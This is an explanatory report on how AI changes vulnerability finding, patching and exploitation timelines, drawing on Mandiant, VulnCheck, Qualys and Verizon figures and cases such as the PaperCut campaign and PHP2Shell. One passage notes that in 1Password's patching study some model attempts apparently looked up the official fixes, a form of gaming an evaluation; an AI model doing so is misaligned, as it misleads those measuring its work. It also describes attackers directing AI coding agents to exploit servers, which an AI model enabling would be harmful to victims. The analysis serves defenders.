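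A month later, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches from the 281 open-source projects it had reported flaws to. The comparison with Mozilla isn't exact, because the flaws differ in severity and many of Anthropic's reports were recent. Mozilla's speed also took a great deal of human work. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla said the team had been working "around the clock" since February.

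Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for companies to scan their own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the tool reported or how serious they were, so the share that customers fixed is unknown. Anthropic attributes much of the speed advantage over open-source patching to companies fixing their own code, whereas most open-source fixes depend on volunteers who hear about the flaw from someone else.

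Mozilla's advantage comes from having the people who find flaws, the people who fix them and the authority to release fixes in one organisation, not from keeping code secret, since Firefox is open-source too. Mozilla can tell its engineers to drop other work for a month, which Anthropic can't ask of a volunteer with a day job.

An owner also skips several steps between a suspected flaw and a patch, such as writing a report for strangers and waiting for an answer. By 2 November, maintainers had not replied about 1,452 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. An owner's engineers know which parts of the program outsiders can reach, so they can judge severity faster, and they already have the tests and release system that a fix needs.

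When a company scans its own code, false alarms waste its own engineers' time, so it has a reason to search only as fast as it can fix. An outside finder can send a volunteer 45 reports in one email with almost no effort, and any false alarms waste the volunteer's time instead. Anthropic paid outside firms to check many of its findings, which limited the problem but left findings waiting to be checked.

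For companies like these, the reduction from 15 days to 5 in the four-stage example may be realistic. But they also build their products on open-source code. In the invented hospital case, the company that made the scan viewer could have fixed its own mistakes quickly with AI, but it would still have had to wait for the volunteer who looked after the image code to fix the flaw in it, or repair its own copy and maintain it from then on.

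### How often AI-written patches work

A shortage of maintainers would matter much less if AI could write patches that nobody had to check, but early attempts were far from this. Meta (2025) noted that when Google first used a language model to repair crashes found by fuzzers, the model fixed 15% of them.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and patch flaws without human help, including some that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the contest's format, says in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that AI tools did better than expected at patching complex flaws. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*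 also found that rates of detection and repair rose from about 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% in September 2025.

Such results can make AI patches look better than they are. A contest organiser who plants a flaw knows what a patch has to stop, but a maintainer may not know every way an attacker could reach a real one. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people who patched software with AI help, warns that standard benchmarks reward patches for passing tests, even if an attacker could still exploit the flaw. It cites an analysis of one popular benchmark in which 31% of the passing patches had benefited from weak tests.

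Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password ran a harder trial for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They chose six serious flaws in programs such as Chrome and the Linux kernel, all disclosed between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the official fixes in training. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or routes through the code. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 make 6,480 attempts to fix the flaws, varying how the models worked and how accurate their instructions were. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

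| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 31% of patches were clean when models received correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. An error in analysing the flaw can therefore spoil the patch too, which is another reason to have someone check the report first.

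Even among the patches that removed the flaw, more than a third were fragile. One of the six flaws let attackers run commands by typing them into a field that the program evaluated as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the input. That stopped the known attack but left the evaluator in place, so a different input might still reach it. A sound fix would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted one.

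These rates don't apply to AI patches in general. The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws, success varied widely between flaws, and AI models did most of the grading. After publication, critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings might have held the models back. More capable models have come out since. But overworked maintainers would most like help with flaws that need complicated fixes.

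AI systems may be especially hard to repair. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested existing repair methods on flaws in software that passes a language model's output to other parts of the program. On average, the methods fixed 25.8% of these flaws, a lower share than for conventional software. The correct patches also changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in AI-related software.

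There is much less evidence on whether maintainers accept AI patches and keep them. The six flaws in the 1Password study already had official fixes, so the study could not measure how many of the AI's patches maintainers would have accepted or later reverted. At curl, a few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but Stenberg writes that more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix.

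Anthropic responded to the 1Password study by saying that models now produce patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended running the patched program against real attacks instead of just reading the new code, and having experts in the software make the final decision. The study's costs support this view. An attempt cost between $2 and $3, so if one patch in four is clean, a maintainer would need about four attempts, or roughly $10, to get a good one. But the maintainer would also have to recognise which of the four was clean, and 1Password's figures don't include the cost of that work.

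## How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Users of a program usually learn of a flaw when the patch comes out, and then they need to know how soon attackers will exploit the flaw. Security analysts measure this as *time-to-exploit*, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack that uses the flaw. The number is negative if the attack came first. In the invented hospital case, the maintainer released the patch on day 20 and attackers broke in on day 22, so time-to-exploit was two days. If the attackers had found the flaw on their own and attacked on day 8, it would have been minus 12 days.

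Attacker time (A) starts on the day attackers get the AI, which is earlier than the patch release that starts time-to-exploit. Outsiders rarely know when a criminal group first got a model, but patch dates are public, so time-to-exploit is the closest measure available.

### Mandiant's averages

The best-known series of figures on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. Three of the figures below are from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*, the 2020 figure is from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, and the last two are from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

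| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Each figure is an average over many flaws, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) calls the latest one a mean. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch. Some summaries count from public disclosure instead, but the two dates often coincide. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws, found that 59% got a patch on the day they became public.

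The average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days to minus 7, but defenders did not have two months to patch the typical exploited flaw even at the start. In the sample that Metrick and colleagues studied, from 2018 and most of 2019, attackers exploited most of the flaws before a patch existed, so the median time-to-exploit was already negative. A few very late attacks probably kept the average high. Two of the flaws dated from 2010 and 2012, and the first known attacks on them came in 2019. A single attack nine years after a patch adds about 55 days to the average of 60 flaws, unless the analysts exclude it as an outlier.

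Mandiant's 2023 sample consisted of 138 flaws that became public that year and that attackers had exploited by the time of the study, published in October 2024. A 2023 flaw that attackers first exploit in 2030 will never count towards the average time to exploitation, so some of the fall in that average is likely to come from how Mandiant chose the flaws.

Attackers also used more zero-days. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that they exploited 97 of the 138 flaws (70%) before a patch existed, compared with the 61% to 62% that CPO Magazine gives for earlier years.

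It is unclear whether attackers became faster at exploiting flaws after a patch. In the 2018–19 sample, 42% of first attacks came after the patch, and about two-thirds of those came within a month. In 2023, 56% of the first attacks that followed a patch came within a month. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant nonetheless believed these attacks were speeding up. The samples are too small to settle the question, with only about 25 flaws in the older group and 41 in the newer one.

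### What a negative average means

Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, three of them 60, 20 and 5 days before the patch and the other two 10 and 40 days after it. The average time from patch to attack is minus 7 days, the same as Mandiant's figure for 2025. But a company that installs every patch within a week is safe from the last two attacks, so patching can still prevent attacks when the average is negative.

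The average can also fall without attackers getting faster. If the maker of the program with the 60-day zero-day had released its patch 30 days sooner, the average would have been minus 1, Mandiant's figure for 2024, even with the attackers doing the same thing on the same day. Better investigation can also lower the average, because tracing a zero-day to an earlier victim moves the recorded date of the first attack back.

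The flaws Mandiant's investigators saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before there was a patch, and three more did after. Time-to-exploit measures only the time to the first attack, so it leaves out the three later groups, which installing the patch quickly could have stopped.

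The averages don't isolate the effect of AI either. Most of the fall had happened by 2023, before AI models were much good at writing exploits. Mandiant says in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that attackers use AI to work faster, but it does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. It blames most successful break-ins in 2025 on ordinary human and organisational failures, but attackers have had much more capable models since then.

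### How many flaws attackers use

Mandiant's averages cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited flaws and measures from the day a flaw's CVE (its public identifier) is published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the list gained 884 flaws in 2025, and that 28.96% of them had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024.

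A maker can release a patch and an advisory before anyone publishes the CVE, and attackers can exploit the flaw in between, so not every flaw attacked before its CVE is published is a zero-day. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the CVE publication date simplifies a more complex reality (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

The share fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, but attacks after publication came sooner. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median delay between publication and evidence of exploitation dropped from 120 days to 80. The full breakdown is in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

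| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (12 months) | 2026 (first 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years later | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years later | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

In both periods, about six in ten of these flaws had no known exploitation until more than a month after publication. A mean of minus 7 days gives a very different impression. If AI is helping attackers work from patches and advisories, the effect should appear mainly in the row for 1–31 days. Attackers exploited almost as many flaws in that window in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. This may be a sign of the effect, but the numbers are small, and VulnCheck concludes that early exploitation is holding steady, with roughly 200 flaws per half-year exploited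 within 31 days of publication.

Attackers also ignore nearly all flaws. VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published that year. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 newly published, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. This ratio is not the share of new flaws that were exploited, because many of the exploited flaws were old.

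The ratio fell because the number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that AI helped to find than other flaws. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, VulnCheck confirmed that 14, or 1.3%, had been exploited. Both figures may rise, since exploitation often starts years after publication and some attacks go unnoticed.

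For the hospital's technicians, this means only one or two updates in a hundred may be urgent. They can't tell in advance exactly which ones, but they can make a good guess. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends patching in as little as three days when, for instance, attackers are already using a flaw or can easily automate the attack.

### Why a patch or a rumour now helps attackers sooner

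Someone looking for a flaw from scratch has to search a whole program without knowing whether it contains a useful one. A patch narrows the search to the lines the maintainer changed. Skilled people have long been able to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, but this took time, and few flaws were worth the effort. AI makes the work cheap enough to try on many more flaws, as Lee's $1,000 Firefox exploits suggest.

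Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. According to the security firm watchTowr, the wording of an advisory or a credible rumour is now often enough for someone willing to pay for the AI's computing time. An attacker who hears that part of a program has a serious flaw knows where to direct the AI and has little doubt that the search will succeed, which is a reason to keep paying when the first attempts find nothing.

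Attackers were already exploiting some flaws very quickly in 2018 and 2019. Metrick and colleagues listed nine from those years that were exploited within two days of someone publishing code that showed how. In those cases, somebody else had done the hard work of writing the code. With capable AI, attackers can more often write it themselves, so defenders can rely less on the days or weeks that used to pass before usable code appeared.

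In July 2026, WordPress site owners had less than two days to patch a flaw before large numbers of requests targeting it arrived, even though it had stayed secret until the patch was released. The security firm ELLIO runs decoy servers that attract and record attacks. These servers received no requests to the affected part of WordPress in the ten days up to the patch on 17 July. The first probe arrived on the morning of 18 July, and large-scale activity began just after midnight, with 7,214 sessions from 98 addresses recorded on 19 July. ELLIO warns against calling all of these sessions exploitation, since some visitors were only checking whether a server was vulnerable.

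Keeping an unpatched flaw secret requires an *embargo*, an agreement among everyone who knows about it to stay silent until a set date. Maintainers of widely used software often include other companies in the embargo so that those companies can have their own updates ready by that date. Every extra participant makes a leak more likely. If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%.

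A vague leak used to do limited damage, because few people could turn it into an attack before the patch came out. If a rumour is now enough to build an attack, maintainers have good reason to tell fewer people and end embargoes sooner. But then fewer companies will have updates ready on the day the flaw is made public, and maintainers will have less time to check that the fix works.

### The PaperCut campaign

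PaperCut makes software that manages printing in schools and offices. On 27 August 2026, the company published an advisory and emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already using. Together, the flaws let an outsider take control of a PaperCut server without a password.

GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet attacks, reconstructed what another attacker did next:

- **27 August:** PaperCut publishes its advisory.
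- **31 August, 14:44 UTC:** The attacker sets up a workspace and downloads the advisory, along with versions of the software from before and after the patch. AI agents then do much of the work, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.
- **By 10 September:** GreyNoise has counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut servers in 48 countries.

Schools and other educational organisations ran 204 of those servers, according to *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026). *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the attacker quickly gained administrator rights over the victim's wider network in at least 12 cases. GreyNoise didn't know whether the attacker planned to steal data or pass the access to others, but earlier break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion.

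The evidence for AI's role is unusually direct. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by a second security firm, Blackpoint Cyber, describes how the firm traced attacks on PaperCut servers to a machine the attackers had left exposed. The machine held what looked like a coding agent's running notes on completed work, obstacles and ideas to try next. The files covered studying the flaws, attacking, analysing failures and trying again. They also recorded interruptions by a user, so a person was still directing the work.

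PaperCut's time-to-exploit is negative because other attackers had used the flaws before 27 August. But this campaign, which had hundreds of victims, began four days after the first patch. AI seems to have helped one attacker use a published fix to break into systems around the world within two weeks, though it wasn't needed to discover the flaws.

Installing the patch promptly might not have been enough. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) noted on 1 September that PaperCut had released a third version of the emergency patch, and that neither of the first two gave full protection. A school whose technician had updated the server on the evening of 27 August had to update it again. In the formula, the school's D ended only when it had installed a patch that worked.

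Defenders could have used similar AI tools, so access was close to simultaneous, but a school still needed a complete patch from PaperCut and someone to install it.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers had to fix two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Defenders had used AI to find the flaws first, or at least early enough to start preparing a fix, but word of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready.

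| Date in October 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An exploitation attempt reaches one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, 21:57 | Another company's decoys receive their first suspicious request |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the emergency patches |
| 21 October, 16:21 | The same decoys record a different kind of attempt |
| 22 October | Attempts number in the millions |
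| 26 October | Still no reports of mass exploitation |
| 28 October | A news report describes 24 compromised firewalls |

The Amazon detection comes from a post by the company's CJ Moses, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). The times of the requests to the other decoys come from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). The estimated time-to-exploit depends heavily on who is monitoring for attacks. Amazon's evidence gives minus four days, while OffSeq's alone would put the first exploitation less than one day before the patch.

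Neither detection is evidence of a successful break-in. OffSeq's decoys only imitate PHP servers, so nobody could have exploited them. The same caution applies to the surge that followed. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reported millions of attempts by 22 October, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported large-scale evidence of exploitation. A day later, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) said the attackers had had "limited success".

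Many site owners tried to protect their sites until they could update. Some put them into maintenance mode, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access. Others looked for a setting they could change, but Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP developer, replied that the only remedy was to update. Taking a site offline cuts its exposure to almost nothing within minutes, which no AI tool can match, but the owner loses the service while the site is down. A news site can accept an afternoon offline more easily than a hospital can.

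The feared mass break-ins had not appeared by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks only on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys. The rapid response probably helped. The flaws may also have been hard to exploit reliably, since both involve errors in how PHP manages memory, and attacks on such errors often work on one server and fail on the next. It was also too early to rule out undetected break-ins, because only five days had passed since the patch and the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days.

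Corvin (2026) reported on 28 October, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, that hackers with suspected links to China had compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries, and had reached a network connected to the US government. Like the hospital with its scan viewer, the owner of a firewall that contains PHP usually has to wait for the firewall's maker to release an update.

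## How long organisations take to install a patch

The PHP maintainers released their emergency patches on 21 October 2026. CISA gave US federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the release, to address the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Most organisations take much longer. In 2025, about a third of affected machines still lacked the patch for a flaw four weeks after CISA warned that attackers were using it.

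Copying new files onto a machine usually takes minutes. Almost all the delay comes from other work and from waiting, so how much time AI can save depends on what organisations are waiting for.

### What organisations wait for

In the invented hospital case, the patch for the image code came out on day 20 and the hospital installed it on day 50. The hospital first had to learn that it was affected. It knew it had bought a scan viewer, but the viewer's maker had chosen the image code, and the hospital may not have had a list of the viewer's components. Some organisations don't even have a full list of their computers. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a study by Qualys, which sells software for tracking and fixing flaws, lists forgotten servers and remote laptops among the machines that take longest to patch.

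Someone then has to decide what to patch first. CISA lists flaws that attackers have already exploited in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The median organisation in Verizon's annual study of data breaches had 16 of these flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The full backlog is far larger, and an older study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that a typical organisation could fix only about one in ten of the flaws in its systems.

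Organisations then test whether the patch is compatible with their other systems. An update to the viewer might stop it reading files from a ten-year-old scanner, and the viewer's maker can't test every combination of equipment that hospitals own. The Cyentia Institute found that firms took 15 times as long to fix half of the flaws in Oracle, HP and IBM products as to fix half of those in Microsoft products. One likely reason is that many of the Oracle, HP and IBM products are databases and servers that other programs depend on.

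In many organisations a manager also has to approve the change, and the technicians then wait for a *maintenance window*, a scheduled period when a system may go offline. If the hospital has a window every second Sunday, an update that is ready on a random day waits a week on average. Many patches also take effect only after a restart. Until the restart, a server can still run the faulty code even though the corrected files are on its disk.

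### Why caution is rational

The security company CrowdStrike gave technicians a good reason to be careful at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when it sent its customers an update that crashed the Windows computers that received it. The update was meant to help detect new attack techniques. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, by the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

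That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them ran essential services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes halted airline services and disruption at healthcare organisations and government agencies. Withdrawing the update didn't revive computers that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explains that the recommended repair was to start the machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. The number of machines online took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

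CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mistake, in which one part of the program supplied 20 values when the update's format required 21. The company had tested the format, but in every test the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never had to read the missing value. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked for the same reason. An automatic checker passed the July update because it was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

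CrowdStrike had also sent the update to everyone at once. It now uses a *staged rollout*, in which a few machines get an update first and larger groups follow if nothing goes wrong. Customers could already choose to keep the program one or two releases behind the latest, but that setting didn't cover this type of update, so computers using it crashed too.

Attackers never exploit most flaws, while a bad update can close a radiology department the same morning. For an average flaw, it is therefore sensible to wait a few days to see whether the update crashes other organisations' computers. Waiting becomes riskier once attackers are known to be using the flaw, and the most detailed measurements of patching cover those cases.

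### How long it takes in practice

Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and every flaw is in CISA's catalogue. Patching time is counted from the day CISA lists the flaw, by which time someone has already exploited it.

| Days after CISA lists the flaw | Still unpatched, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
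| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Patching had improved by 2024, then fell back to roughly its 2023 level. Qualys attributes the decline to a heavier workload. The number of records grew by 78% between 2024 and 2025, while the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at 9 days. That median leaves out the 47 million cases that were still open, which can make patching look much faster than it is. The same study's figure of about 12% still unpatched after 90 days apparently also covers only flaws that organisations eventually fixed.

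Verizon's results for whole organisations are worse. The roughly 13,000 organisations it studied fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. This is probably much longer than Qualys's 9 days because Verizon counts a flaw as patched only when the last machine is fixed. If a company patches nine computers in a week and the tenth after six weeks, it adds nine short times and one long one to Qualys's data, but only a single time of six weeks to Verizon's.

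Organisations fix exploited flaws faster than other flaws. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, an older study of more than 500 organisations, found that half of flaws of all kinds took at least 90 days to fix and 18% were still open after a year. A later analysis of the same data put the median time to fix at 159 days.

The share of vulnerabilities still open a week after detection stayed between 58% and 64% in all four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports Verizon's suggestion that this might be a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching that depends on human decisions, maintenance windows and approvals. Qualys, where Abbasi works, takes this as proof that organisations need automated patching, which it sells. But four years of similar averages don't establish a limit for every organisation, and the Cyentia Institute found that the best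 organisations patched three times as fast as the average one.

All these figures describe the period before AI began finding flaws in such large numbers. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predates the latest models and advises organisations to prepare for an influx of patches. CISA's catalogue grew from just over 1,500 flaws in February 2026 to 1,814 by early December, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. If patching capacity stays the same, the 2026 curve is likely to be worse.

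### Half-life and exposure

A *patch half-life* is the time in which half of the systems that still lack a patch get it. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, the source of the 159-day figure, recommends it over the average time to fix, because a team can improve its average by doing the easy fixes and leaving the hard ones open. If the half-life is always h days, then t days after the patch comes out

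**unpatched share = 2^(−t/h)**

With a half-life of 30 days, 25% of machines are still exposed on day 60, after two half-lives. If attackers speed up and start on day 5 instead of day 60, 89% are exposed when the attack begins. To bring that back down to 25%, defenders would have to match the attackers' twelvefold speedup by cutting the half-life to 2.5 days.

Suppose instead that AI makes both sides twice as fast, so the half-life falls from 30 days to 15 and the first attack moves from day 5 to day 2.5. The exposed share is still 89%, because t/h hasn't changed. But defenders patch the remaining machines twice as fast, which halves the *machine-days of exposure*, the total number of days that machines spend unpatched after the first attack. This total is the number of machines exposed at the first attack multiplied by the average time until they are patched, which is h/ln 2, or about 1.44h.

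For 1,000 machines, the cases compare as follows:

| Half-life | First attack | Machines exposed at first attack | Machine-days of exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 60 | 250 | about 10,800 |
| 30 days | Day 5 | 891 | about 38,600 |
| 15 days | Day 2.5 | 891 | about 19,300 |
| 2.5 days | Day 5 | 250 | about 900 |

The share exposed at first attack matters most when attackers can hit every vulnerable machine within hours, because patches installed after that come too late. Machine-days matter more when attackers work through their victims gradually, as in the PaperCut campaign, where each extra day gave the attacker time to reach more schools. In that situation, making both sides twice as fast helps defenders.

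A single company may care more about its last unpatched machine, since one can be enough to let an attacker in. With 1,000 machines, the expected number still unpatched falls below one after about ten half-lives, or about 300 days if each half-life is 30 days.

Even a short patching half-life doesn't help on the day attackers first use a zero-day, because there is no patch to install. Installing the patch quickly once it comes out doesn't fix machines that are already compromised, either. In The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, CISA warns that "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor". Its new rules therefore require federal agencies, in some cases, to check whether someone has already broken in.

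The formula also assumes a constant half-life, but in practice the half-life lengthens over time. Qualys's 2025 figures imply a half-life of about 22 days in the first four weeks, 82 days between day 28 and day 91, and more than ten months in the second half of the year. At the early pace, fewer than one case in 100,000 would still have been unpatched after a year, but the actual share was 9%. Organisations patch the easy machines first. Qualys says the rest often have no clear owner, run on old systems or can't easily go offline.

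### Software that updates itself

Few people go through any of this to update their web browser. The browser downloads the update in the background, and the user gets the new version at the next restart. The browser's maker can do this because it controls the whole program and can quickly send out another update if something breaks. A faulty update also does less harm, since the user can usually open a different browser.

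Phones work similarly, although many Android users must wait for the manufacturer to adapt Google's fix. With a cloud service, the provider patches its own servers and protects every customer at once, including those who never heard of the flaw. A hospital that used a cloud-based scan viewer would no longer have to wait for a quiet night to update it, but a bad update could disable the viewer at every hospital that used the service.

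CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how fast automatic delivery can be, reaching more than 100,000 machines a minute on average. A correct patch sent the same way could have halved the number of vulnerable machines in less than an hour, while the company servers in Qualys's data took about three weeks to reach that point. Automatic updates still leave some time for an attack, as Lee's Firefox exploits showed, because a browser left open for a week keeps running the old code.

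### What AI can shorten

At the hospital, AI could help with most of the steps between the patch and its installation. In this breakdown of the hospital's 30 days, all the numbers are invented:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's maker adopts the corrected image code | 10 days | 4 days |
| The hospital learns that it is affected | 3 days | 0 days |
| The update waits behind others | 6 days | 1 day |
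| Technicians test it | 5 days | 2 days |
| A manager approves it and they wait for a quiet night | 6 days | 6 days |
| **Total** | **30 days** | **13 days** |

The hospital would be safe on day 33 instead of day 50. The attackers broke in on day 22, so the gap would shrink from 28 days to 11.

Inventory is the most promising of these steps. An AI agent can read purchase records, search servers and compare the components of each program with new advisories without changing anything on the machines. It can't search a laptop that is switched off or a server it has no permission to enter. Inventory work is tedious and organisations often neglect it, but some now have a legal duty to do it. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June requires federal agencies to identify and tag every machine they expose to the internet.

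**Ranking** flaws can save a lot of time even without AI. The same directive requires agencies to patch a flaw within three days if attackers are already using it, can automate the attack and can reach the machine from the internet. Agencies have two weeks to patch some other flaws, and many can wait for the next regular update. At one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a patch within three days and more than 60% could wait. AI could apply such rules to thousands of flaws. But if it overrates their severity, as Claude did in Project Glasswing, the ranking is useless because nearly every flaw looks urgent.

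The previous limits for the most urgent flaws were 15 and 30 days. CISA did not set the new limit below three days because most agencies could not patch within 24 hours, as CISA official Chris Butera explained in *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026). Three days would be a large improvement on the 2025 averages, but it would still be a day too slow for the hypothetical hospital.

**Compatibility tests** suit AI well because it can set up a copy of a server, install the patch there and compare the two. It can also write tests that people didn't think of. The test that CrowdStrike lacked, with a specific value in the 21st field, is simple to write once someone notices it is missing. But a copied server doesn't have the hospital's old scanner attached or 200 doctors opening images at once, so a good result is only partial evidence that the update is safe.

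A **staged rollout** updates one group of machines at a time, and it can catch some faults the tests miss because the first group is in real use. AI can monitor those machines and reverse the update if it finds a fault, but it can't make slow faults appear sooner. If the update breaks only the monthly billing run, nobody will know until the end of the month. Even with only one day between groups, a rollout in four groups reaches the last group three days after the first. The hospital could put machines that face the internet in an early group, which protects them sooner but makes them among the first to fail if the update is bad.

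There is little evidence from 2026 on how much time AI saves at any of these steps. Qualys credits good threat information, ranking and automation for the 12% of cases in 2025 in which organisations patched a flaw before CISA listed it. These cases show that early patching is possible, but ordinary monthly updates would also have fixed some flaws before CISA listed them.

Approval is harder to speed up because someone has to take responsibility for the update. A hospital could decide in advance that any update passing certain tests can be installed at night without a signature. That would save several days and doesn't require AI, although a manager might agree more readily if the tests were better. The hospital would have to accept that an update will occasionally take a system down.

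### Delaying updates on purpose

Installing every update immediately is also dangerous if an attacker controls the update. Developers build most programs partly from *packages*, pieces of ready-made code downloaded from public registries. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version of a package, and automatic tools may then install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices.

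In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider (2026) reports that attackers compromised three widely used tools, Trivy, LiteLLM and axios, in under two weeks in March 2026. According to an article by the security firm ReversingLabs, axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other packages depend on it. A team with a patch half-life of one hour would have been among the most likely victims.

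Some teams therefore use a *cooldown*, a setting that refuses any package version less than, say, seven days old. William Woodruff analysed ten attacks and found that in eight of them attackers had less than a week to do harm (Nesbitt, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, 2026). Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) reports that most malicious versions disappear from the registries within hours or days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists six common tools whose developers added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026 to slow the spread of malicious packages.

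Cooldowns work only if somebody examines the new version while everyone else waits. Security companies that scan package registries can do this, and AI should make their scans faster and cheaper. But if people usually discovered malicious packages because the first users were compromised, a cooldown that everyone adopted would mostly delay discovery.

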